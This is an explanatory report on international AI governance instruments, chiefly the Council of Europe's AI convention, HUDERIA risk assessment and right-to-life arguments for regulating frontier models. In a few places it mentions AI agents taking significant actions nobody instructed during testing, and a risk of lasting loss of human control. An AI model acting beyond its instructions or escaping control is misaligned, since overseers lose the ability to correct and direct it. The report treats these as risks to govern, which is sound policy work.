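# International AI governance instruments: the bodies that make them and how rights-based and safety-based framings treat frontier models

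## The bodies, the two framings and six questions to ask of an instrument

International AI governance is the set of agreements and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). No single organisation runs it. Governments have agreed texts on AI at the United Nations (UN), at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy democracies), at the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union), at meetings of the G7 and at a series of summits devoted to AI. The European Union (EU) and some American states have also passed their own laws. This report calls each of these organisations, legislatures and recurring meetings a venue, and the text it produces an instrument.

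Instruments differ in legal force, in the people they cover and in the dangers their drafters had in mind. These differences matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. One fear about these models is catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control. Individual laws set their own thresholds for it. The EU's AI Act uses a related term, systemic risk, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

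### Kinds of instrument and whom they bind

Treaties are the strongest commitments states make to one another. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations, under international law, by which the parties intend to create legal rights and duties. States also call treaties conventions, charters, protocols or agreements, but the same basic rules apply to all of them. "Convention" usually means a formal treaty open to many states. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail to national law or later protocols. For example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 set general objectives for protecting the ozone layer, and states added specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol two years later. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI is also a framework convention, but it has no protocol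 so far.

A declaration is usually weaker, because states often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and not taking on legal duties. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives a counterexample in the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China concluded as a treaty. Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended, which can be hard to establish. The intention is clear for the AI summit declarations, since the governments that signed them made only political promises.

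Recommendations come from standing organisations. The OECD's governing Council can adopt a Decision, which binds every member that did not abstain, or a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. A Recommendation still carries a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to implement it. For AI, the Council chose a Recommendation, as did UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture.

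The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, works through resolutions. These do not bind states on matters such as AI safety, but within the UN system the Assembly can use them to create bodies and call meetings. Most of its actions on AI that have had practical consequences have been of this kind.

An EU regulation differs from all of these. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, it needs no national law to implement it. It binds both governments and private companies in the EU's single market, and people can rely on it in ordinary courts. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen documents on AI from international and EU bodies and found only one binding regulation, the EU AI Act. The Act also applies to some providers outside the EU when the results of their systems have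 effects inside it.

A treaty binds only the states and organisations that join it, so a developer acquires duties only when one of those parties imposes them through its own law. When the EU joined the Council of Europe's convention, for instance, it declared that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies through the AI Act (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Recommendations sometimes address companies directly. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) "calls on" everyone with an active role in the life of an AI system to follow its principles, but it does not legally require companies to do so.

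"Binding" therefore means that breaking the text breaches law, and "non-binding" means that it breaches only a political promise. Both terms need a statement of who would be in breach, because the same text can affect different parties differently. American Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, for example, is a legal act that directs federal agencies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework it creates for developers as voluntary: a company may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

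### From signature to entry into force

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone. The negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing shows that a state intends to continue the process but does not yet make it a party. A signatory agrees to be legally bound when it ratifies the treaty. The time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. Finally, the treaty enters into force, usually once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and only for states that have done so.

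The Council of Europe's convention shows how far apart these stages can be. It had ten signatories on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It therefore needs at least four more, including three from member states, because the EU is not a member state.

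In the meantime, a signatory must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is limited and does not oblige a government to pass any law. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now serves mostly as a signal. Governments gain the reputational benefit when they sign, while parliamentary votes, legal reviews and new domestic rules come later.

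### Two framings, applied to two cases

Suppose an employer uses an AI system to sort job applications, and the system ranks women below men with the same record. A drafter with a rights-based framing starts from the applicant, an identifiable person whose right not to suffer discrimination has been violated by the employer. The resulting rule gives her notice that a machine assessed her, enough information to contest the result, a human who can reverse it, and a court or regulator that can order a remedy. The OECD text includes a provision of this type, under which people adversely affected by an AI system should receive the information they need to challenge its output.

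A drafter with a safety-based framing considers whether the same system could cause severe harm and finds little risk of it. The rejection is unjust, but the employer can reverse it and it kills no one. She might require the employer to test the system for errors before using it, or she might leave the matter entirely to employment law.

Now suppose a developer has trained a model that can guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen. The harm would be vast and irreversible, so the safety-based drafter needs a rule that takes effect before it occurs, not after a victim complains. She requires the developer to test for this ability and, if the tests find it, to add safeguards, restrict access, protect the model from theft or withhold it altogether.

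The rights-based drafter can also appeal to everyone's right to life. But while a rule could still help prevent an epidemic, she cannot name the person whose right is in danger, and explanation, complaint and compensation all come afterwards. A developer that screens every conversation for signs of weapons work is also reading its users' private messages, and somebody has to set limits on that. The safety-based drafter could easily miss this problem, but the rights-based drafter would notice it.

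The rights-based framing treats AI as something that may violate the rights of identifiable people, and leads to safeguards and remedies. The safety-based framing treats AI as a source of severe harm, and leads to testing, limits and precautions before the harm occurs. Most instruments combine the two, so it is often more accurate to describe the framing of a provision than of a whole text. The OECD Council's Recommendation has one principle on human rights and democratic values and another on robustness and safety. In 2024 the Council strengthened the safety principle so that people can override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The EU AI Act sorts systems by their danger to health, safety and fundamental rights together.

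Besides rights and safety, many governments come to these venues for development, including computing power, training, infrastructure and a say in decisions. The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a further concern, exclusion from rule-making. It argues that frameworks such as the AI Act and the OECD principles spread even though most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania had no part in writing them. It cites an internet penetration rate of 37% in Africa against 67% worldwide. The African Union designed its AI strategy around Africa's own social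 and economic barriers. The strategy groups risks as environmental, system-level, structural and risks to African values, so it covers electronic waste, unemployment and the loss of indigenous knowledge as well as biased decisions.

The other framing is economic competition, which is strongest where the great powers convene. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative of December 2025, is about secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization before Pax Silica began, and uses it to present itself as a partner for countries that want their own AI capability. In such venues, a rule on dangerous models competes for attention with chips and market access.

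### The venues, 2019 to 2026

None of these bodies labels its own work as rights-based or safety-based. The last column below gives the emphasis of each main text, though another reader could judge the mixed ones differently.

| Venue | Members or participants | Main AI instrument | Year | Binding force | Dominant framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 members; 47 adherents to the text in 2024, including the EU | Recommendation on AI | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | Non-binding | Mixed: rights, safety and economic growth |
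| UNESCO | 193 countries | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Non-binding | Rights |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | 2023 | Non-binding | Safety |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 states and the EU in 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Non-binding | Safety |
| European Union | 27 states | AI Act | 2024 | Binding on companies and governments | Rights and safety together |
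| African Union | 55 states | Continental AI Strategy | 2024 | Non-binding | Development |
| Council of Europe | 46 states; the treaty is open to others | Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | Binding on parties once in force; not in force in October 2026 | Rights |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Resolution 79/325, on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | 2025 | Non-binding on states | Mixed, with development prominent |
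| California legislature | One US state | SB 53 | 2025 | Binding on frontier developers | Safety |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in mid-2026 | Pax Silica Declaration | 2025 | Non-binding | Competition |
| US federal government | One state | Executive Order 14409 | 2026 | Directs agencies; voluntary for developers | Security and competition |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | Founding agreement | 2026 | Creates an organisation; no clear commitments on AI so far | Development |

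The OECD adopted the first of these instruments in May 2019, and within weeks the G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from its text. UNESCO followed in 2021. The OECD and UNESCO texts covered AI in general, at a time when few governments thought of a single model as dangerous in itself. That changed in 2023, when the G7 and the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, turned to the most capable models and the companies that build them. Both produced only non-binding commitments. Binding texts followed in 2024. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August, and the Council of Europe opened its convention for signature in September. The African Union had adopted its strategy that July.

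Since then the number of venues has grown faster than the number of duties. The General Assembly created its panel and its dialogue in 2025. California passed the one new law in the table that binds developers. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 met at Évian, all 193 UN members met in Geneva and China gathered signatures in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion held shortly afterwards, in which some specialists saw China's new organisation as more about optics than clear commitments, and several questioned what Pax Silica can offer without a public roadmap. The meeting was small and the speakers are anonymous, so these views are only informed opinion. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

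### What sets frontier models apart for a rule-maker

Very few organisations can build a frontier model. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, according to the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as described by Tanner and colleagues. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading model will reach a billion dollars by 2027. This concentration helps rule-makers in one respect, because the American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has needed agreements with just five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) to cover much of the American frontier. It is also their main difficulty, because a text supported by a hundred governments but not by the United States and China does not cover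 about nine-tenths of that computing power.

A frontier model can also do harm before release, when its developer uses it inside the company (internal deployment), tests it with access to tools and networks, or fails to stop a thief from copying it. In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face suffered a breach that arose from OpenAI's tests of unreleased models. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that in October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Most product law assumes that danger starts when a product reaches a customer, but a duty that starts when a company puts a product on the market comes too late for such cases.

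The UN panel's scientists say governments face a dilemma because they need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. They found that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If the doubling held throughout, that capacity grew between about 12-fold and 76-fold in the 25 months from September 2024 to October 2026, a period in which the Council of Europe's convention gained only one ratification. Growth in software capacity doesn't directly measure danger, such as the risk from pathogens, but it does show how quickly a threshold or a list of known hazards can go out of date.

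The companies hold much of the existing evidence. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers reduce risk internally, beyond the documents the developers choose to publish. Several wanted continuous assessment instead of a single check before release, since models change and unexpected abilities turn up later. Some also proposed separating what a company must tell the public from what it should tell only institutions and evaluators, which is sensible when a full description of a weakness would help an attacker.

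### Six questions

These features suggest what to ask of any instrument that someone puts forward as a protection against dangerous AI.

1. Whom does it bind? A handful of companies in two countries build most frontier models, so a duty that reaches neither those companies nor their governments changes little.
2. What triggers the duty? A general-purpose model has no single use, and a trigger tied to one use, such as hiring, can miss a dangerous ability that no customer has yet put to work.
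3. At which stage does the duty apply? Harm can occur in training, in testing or in internal deployment, before any release.
4. What must the duty-holder do? When capability outruns evidence, a duty to test and report produces knowledge that a general duty to be "safe" or "responsible" does not.
5. Who checks, and with what consequence? Outsiders see little of a developer's internal practice, so without a checker who has access and some power, compliance rests on the developer's word.
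6. What or whom does it leave out? A single exemption, for national security or for research, say, or one absent country can remove the very model that worried the drafters.

An invented rule can illustrate the questions. Under this rule, an employer who rejects an applicant with the help of an AI system must, on request, have a person review the decision. The rule binds employers. It applies only after the system has been used, because a rejection triggers it. The employer owes the applicant a review, which a labour court can order. The rule may be excellent for its own purpose, but it might never require the developer of the pathogen model to do anything, because that developer has rejected no applicant.

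To reach that developer, a drafter would have to change nearly every answer. The law would have to bind the developer itself, and its trigger would be either a dangerous capability or the amount of computing power used in training. The duty would start before release and require tests and safeguards, and an outside body would have access to the model and the power to stop its release. The sixth question would still have an answer, because such a law applies only within the jurisdiction of the state that passes it, and a developer outside that jurisdiction could train the same model.

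## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, number 225 in the organisation's treaty series (CETS 225), is the first binding international treaty on the subject. It is framed around rights, so it fits the case of a job applicant rejected by an AI system much better than that of a model that can help someone make a pathogen. Some of its duties could still apply to the developer of such a model, depending mostly on choices that the negotiators left to each government.

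### Who negotiated it, and what they conceded

The Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty began in 2019 with a temporary committee, which proposed the elements of a legal framework in December 2021. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, then asked a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft a convention. The ministers wanted general principles, a text "conducive to innovation" and participation by countries outside Europe. The new committee first met in Rome in April 2022, and the ministers adopted its text on 17 May 2024.

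All 46 member states and the EU negotiated the convention. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists eleven more states that took part as observers: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Because they helped to draft the text, they can sign it on the same terms as members. China did not take part, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the parties unanimously agree to invite it.

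One dispute was over how the convention should treat private companies. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), cites a January 2024 Euractiv report that the EU was preparing to oppose a carve-out for the private sector. The final text does not fully exempt companies. Every party must address the risks that private companies create, but may do so by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other measures. When it announced the treaty, the Council of Europe said it allowed this choice because legal systems differ around the world. It did not name the governments that had asked for it.

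In September 2023 civil society groups asked the member states to leave national security out of the text, or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights under strict conditions. The negotiators kept an exemption for it. This exemption and the clause on companies made the treaty easier to accept for governments that prefer voluntary rules for companies or want few limits on their security work. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all signed on the first day. The negotiators probably accepted the two clauses to keep such states in the talks, though this is an inference.

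### Purpose and private companies

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contains the full text of the convention. Under Article 1, the convention's purpose is to make activities throughout the life of an AI system fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The drafters give eight examples of these activities, from planning and data collection through testing and release to retirement.

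The convention creates no new human rights. Governments must "adopt or maintain" measures that apply their existing obligations to AI, and they scale those measures to the severity and probability of harm. Because the text includes "maintain", a government that believes its discrimination and privacy laws already suffice need not pass anything new. The drafters also accept official guidance, administrative measures and industry agreements as possible means.

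Under Article 3, the convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, the party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the principles, the remedies and the duties on risk, or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe accepts that such measures may be voluntary, and a party can amend its declaration at any time. A government can therefore meet its binding duty with a scheme that binds no company. Because frontier developers are mostly private companies, this choice matters more for them than anything else in the treaty.

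### The exemptions

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. A frontier developer's work for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention. The convention still covers the developer's commercial use of the same model, as well as ordinary police work. Activities under the exemption must still comply with international law, including other human rights treaties.

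The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters copied the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes defence from everything the organisation does, so it was hardly a concession to anyone.

The exemption for research and development in Article 3(3) matters most for unreleased models. It covers systems "not yet made available for use", unless the developer tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption probably applies if a developer tests the pathogen model in a sealed environment. It may not apply if the model can reach outside networks during the test or if the testers could leak its output, but a government would first have to reach that conclusion. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether internal deployment counts.

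Once a developer releases a system, the drafters expect its earlier design and development to comply with the convention in principle as well. This gives developers some reason to take care from the start, but it does little about harm that occurs before release.

### Principles, remedies and the duty to manage risk

Articles 7 to 13 set out seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The drafters kept them general so that governments could apply them as circumstances change. Reliability is the principle closest to a safety-based framing, and its wording is among the weakest. Governments must take measures "as appropriate" to promote it, and these "could include" requirements on quality and security. The convention calls on governments to support safe innovation by enabling supervised environments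 where developers can test systems.

The remedies in Articles 14 and 15 are firmer. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that it is documented and that authorised bodies can obtain the information. Affected people must get enough information to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. They should normally also be told that they are dealing with a machine. Each party decides what counts as a significant effect, but the rejected applicant has a reasonable claim to all of these protections.

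The drafters' commentary on Article 15 recommends that, where appropriate, human oversight should ensure that a system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its human operator. This idea belongs as much to the safety-based framing, and a rule against loss of control might be worded similarly. However, the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and this passage concerns systems that make or inform decisions affecting people's rights.

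Article 16, the main preventive duty, requires governments to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use and of the severity and probability of harm. They must apply repeatedly throughout the system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before a system's first release and after significant changes.

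Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that makes the assessment can comply without banning anything. Because the paragraph covers uses of AI, it fits a ban on, for example, a form of mass surveillance better than a halt to training a dangerous model.

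### The Conference of the Parties

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. The Conference can recommend interpretations, exchange information, propose amendments and help to settle disputes. It cannot fine governments or order them to change their laws. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about the AI activities of public authorities and private actors.

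Each party handles routine supervision itself and must set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources for the task. Parties must also share relevant information, as appropriate, on serious effects of AI, including risks that have arisen in research or in the private sector. The research exemption does not remove this duty to share information, so the duty is one of the few in the treaty that could apply to an unreleased frontier model.

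The convention would be hard to amend because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. However, its preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues, which could include a protocol on frontier models.

### HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks

Article 16 specifies what an assessment must take into account, but not how to carry one out. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) provides a method, developed from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. HUDERIA is short for a risk and impact assessment from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. One of the guidance's examples is a regional employment agency that uses AI to filter and rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public contracts. The details below are invented to show what the agency's staff would do at each of the four stages.

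1. Context-based risk analysis. The team records what the system is for, which data it uses, how far people are involved and whom it may affect. It looks for risk factors in the setting, the design and the planned use, such as a history of discrimination or poor training data. For each possible harm it then estimates scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. The first three together make up severity. Finally, the team decides whether to stop the assessment because the risks are insignificant, continue it, or abandon the system. A set of "zero questions" helps here, for example whether an existing process would do the job better and how someone might misuse the system.
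2. Stakeholder engagement. If the risks justify it, the team identifies the people most exposed and considers what its own members may fail to see because of their backgrounds. It sets objectives, chooses a method and consults. Women returning to work might explain that the system marks them down for gaps in employment.
3. Risk and impact assessment. The team works out how each harm could come about and estimates the four variables again with the new information. It also considers cumulative effects, such as several agencies using the same system and shutting the same people out of work.
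4. Mitigation plan. The guidance ranks the options as avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The agency could remove employment gaps from the ranking, have staff review low scores, reopen wrongly rejected applications and, as a last resort, pay compensation.

The team then repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

This method can account for catastrophic risk. The pathogen model would score highest for scale and scope and lowest for reversibility, and the preference for avoiding harm supports withholding it. But the analysis starts from a system's purpose and context, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The probability rating depends on evidence that the harm is likely, which is scarce for an event that has never happened. The guidance also sets no fixed formula for combining the four variables, so two careful teams could give the same small chance of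 mass death very different priority.

HUDERIA has no legal force, and the Council of Europe states that it is not a means of implementing the convention. Governments may use all of it, part of it or another method, as long as they meet the duties in Article 16. The Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. Between the two approvals, the organisation opened a HUDERIA academy and an online platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025).

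### Three declarations, one ratification

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the convention's Chapters II to VI to companies that place AI systems on its market, make them available or use them there. Norway says it will apply the same chapters to private actors but does not name a law. Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures" instead, without specifying them.

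As written, Norway's promise is the widest because it has no condition about a market. The EU's is the easiest to check because anyone can read the AI Act and see what a company must do. But when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, it also postponed part of its means of carrying out the convention. Ukraine's declaration gives an outsider almost nothing to measure. The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can still make their choice when they ratify.

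The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention in May 2026, and this was still the only ratification in late October.

The 21 signatories are 15 member states, five of the eleven observer states and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member countries has signed separately. Unless more members sign, the three member-state ratifications the convention still needs must come from those 15. Switzerland is one candidate, and a conference in Zurich in September discussed its path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following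 month. For example, a fifth ratification on 15 December 2026 would bring it into force on 1 April 2027.

### The six questions

1. Whom does it bind? It binds the states that ratify it and the EU, but nobody until it enters into force. It reaches a developer only through a party's own measures. A federal state may also limit what it takes on for its constituent states, as long as the central government remains bound.
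2. What triggers the duty? The trigger is any activity in an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The pathogen model fits, because it threatens lives. However, the treaty contains no threshold of capability or computing power that would oblige a government to look at it.
3. At which stage does the duty apply? It applies from design to retirement, except for much of the research and testing before release.
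4. What must the duty-holder do? A government must have measures for managing risk, and must provide remedies. The treaty prescribes no test for dangerous capabilities, and no duty on developers to report incidents or protect a model from theft.
5. Who checks, and with what consequence? National oversight bodies check first, and the Conference of the Parties reviews what governments report. Penalties for a company depend entirely on national law.
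6. What or whom does it leave out? It leaves out defence, national security work if a party so chooses, most unreleased research systems and every state that does not join. At present that includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

### The critics and the negotiators' defence

CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected when the committee excluded civil society organisations from the drafting group in January 2023. The Council of Europe emphasises that 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The two accounts are compatible, because an organisation can comment at the full sessions without belonging to the group in which governments settle the wording.

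On substance, the critics feared that an exemption for national security would help authoritarian governments. As a fallback, they had asked that any restriction of rights on this ground be clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The Council of Europe's commentary repeats much of this test, but as a requirement that other human rights treaties already impose. An intelligence agency that uses AI must therefore still respect privacy and the right to life where those treaties bind its government. The critics are largely right about the exemption, however, because it removes the safeguards that the convention itself adds, including risk assessment, documentation and independent oversight.

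In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy authority, expressed concern about the draft's scope, its clarity and its lack of clear prohibitions. The final text does not prohibit any specific use of AI. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, believes that ethical principles and policies that companies adopt voluntarily are inadequate, and wants legal regulation. But Article 3(1)(b) allows a government to rely on voluntary measures. If the United States ratified the treaty, it could argue that its voluntary arrangement for access to models before release was an appropriate measure.

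The negotiators defend this flexibility by pointing out that their states' legal systems differ, that AI has a very wide range of uses, and that each state already has courts and regulators that protect human rights. They also argue that general duties covering a system's whole life should survive changes in technology better than a list of current dangers. This last argument has some force for frontier models, whose abilities can make a detailed rule obsolete within a year or two. But someone still has to decide what a general duty requires of a particular model, and the convention leaves that to each government.

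The convention's flexibility has brought the EU and the United States to sign the same treaty, which a stricter text might not have done, but no observer state has ratified it yet. The drafters expect governments that choose the lighter option for private companies to change their approach over time, and other governments could press them to do so at the Conference of the Parties. According to Portfolio, this prospect may be one reason governments hesitate. Once the convention is in force, the Conference would begin to interpret it, follow how governments carry it out and build shared expectations of what they should do.

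## Whether human rights law already requires states to prevent an AI catastrophe

The Council of Europe's convention creates no new rights, and it does not yet bind anyone. Older human rights treaties are already in force, however. If one of them obliges governments to protect people from dangerous AI, they owe that protection now, whether or not they ever ratify the new convention. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that such a duty exists even for the most extreme danger, human extinction. The three law professors reason as follows:

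1. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
2. Where the harm would be grave and irreversible, this duty applies even if scientists cannot agree how likely it is.
3. AI development may threaten human survival, and experts do not agree how likely that is.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development to reduce the threat.

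The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Human rights courts have long accepted that states must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. The premise about AI is modest because it requires only that the risk be uncertain and not zero. In a 2022 survey that the professors cite, over a third of AI researchers believed AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The main difficulty is extending this duty from foreseeable threats to uncertain ones.

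### What the right to life requires

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life and requires states to protect the right to life by law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the Covenant and publishes its interpretation in general comments. These comments do not bind states by themselves, but courts and governments give them weight. The Committee adopted *General comment No. 36*, on the right to life, in 2018.

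One part of the right to life forbids state agents to kill unless doing so is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Druzin and colleagues argue that no aim could justify a state AI programme that ended in human extinction. But this prohibition does not apply to private companies, which build most frontier models, because human rights treaties place their duties on states.

According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the duty to protect life requires states to adopt laws or other measures against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private persons and companies. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The duty is one of due diligence, so states must make reasonable efforts but need not succeed or take on a disproportionate burden. For example, the Committee wants states to supervise private hospitals and transport companies continuously. If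 a government knew that a developer's model could guide someone through making a pathogen, it would struggle to justify supervising that developer less closely than hospitals.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied two standards. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police protection for a family, it asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. This standard would exclude most catastrophic risks from AI, since no one can say who will die or when. The Court has recognised a broader duty for dangerous activities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed 39 people who lived beside it, and the Court held that Turkey should have acted beforehand. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and must require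 its operators to take practical precautions.

Turkey owed this duty whether or not anyone could identify the victims in advance. This removes part of the difficulty of drafting rights-based rules for the pathogen model, whose future victims are also unknown. The Court has also applied the duty to natural disasters, so a state could not avoid it by arguing that an AI system had acted without human control.

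However, the officials in Istanbul had an expert report that warned of an explosion two years before it happened. A developer's test results could provide a similar warning about a pathogen model. Human extinction through loss of control has no comparable record, so Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle.

### Precaution and its disputed status

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, if serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment because they lack full scientific certainty. Druzin and colleagues trace the same idea through treaties on climate, the oceans, chemicals and biotechnology. They conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and that it applies to AI.

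Other lawyers doubt this, as the professors note. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle or as part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limits the principle to the environment.

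Druzin and colleagues show that courts have already used precaution to decide what due diligence requires, which is a better reply than their claim about a general principle. In the same 2011 opinion, the tribunal found that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a potential risk. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court relied on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had not properly assessed the dangers of a gold mine. The applicants won even though they had not proved that cyanide from the mine had made one of them ill. The Human Rights Committee and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights have both endorsed a precautionary approach to the right to life. If the right to life calls for precaution, the principle's status in the rest of international law matters much less.

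These authorities are mostly about environmental harm, though, and the Committee referred in its endorsement to environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues extend the reasoning to AI by analogy, arguing that courts should interpret the right to life so that it protects people effectively. They quote Yuval Shany, the general comment's lead author, who said that states must deal with the causes of a violation because they cannot intervene at the last minute. The analogy is reasonable, but they cite no court or committee that has applied it to AI.

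It is also unclear how much precaution demands. On the strictest interpretation, a developer would have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers hold most of the information, but they concede that it lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in a dispute over pulp mills that a precautionary approach does not necessarily shift the burden of proof.

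On the weakest interpretation, precaution only permits a state to act. That would still help a government that restricted frontier models and then faced a trade complaint. The WTO's Appellate Body has allowed governments to base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The government could therefore argue that it did not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely before acting.

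Opponents of regulation object that it would limit the benefits of AI. John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that these benefits are certain while the existential risk is not, so regulators should wait until they know more. The reply draws on Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

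This reply justifies some precaution, but the downsides of precaution still matter. AI may also save lives, and UNESCO has encouraged states to use it against disease outbreaks, so the right to life can also weigh in favour of using AI. The Human Rights Committee's limit on disproportionate burdens gives governments another reason to consider those downsides. When the size of a risk is unknown, a claimant could more easily justify demanding testing, reporting and security than demanding a halt to development.

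### What the climate rulings suggest

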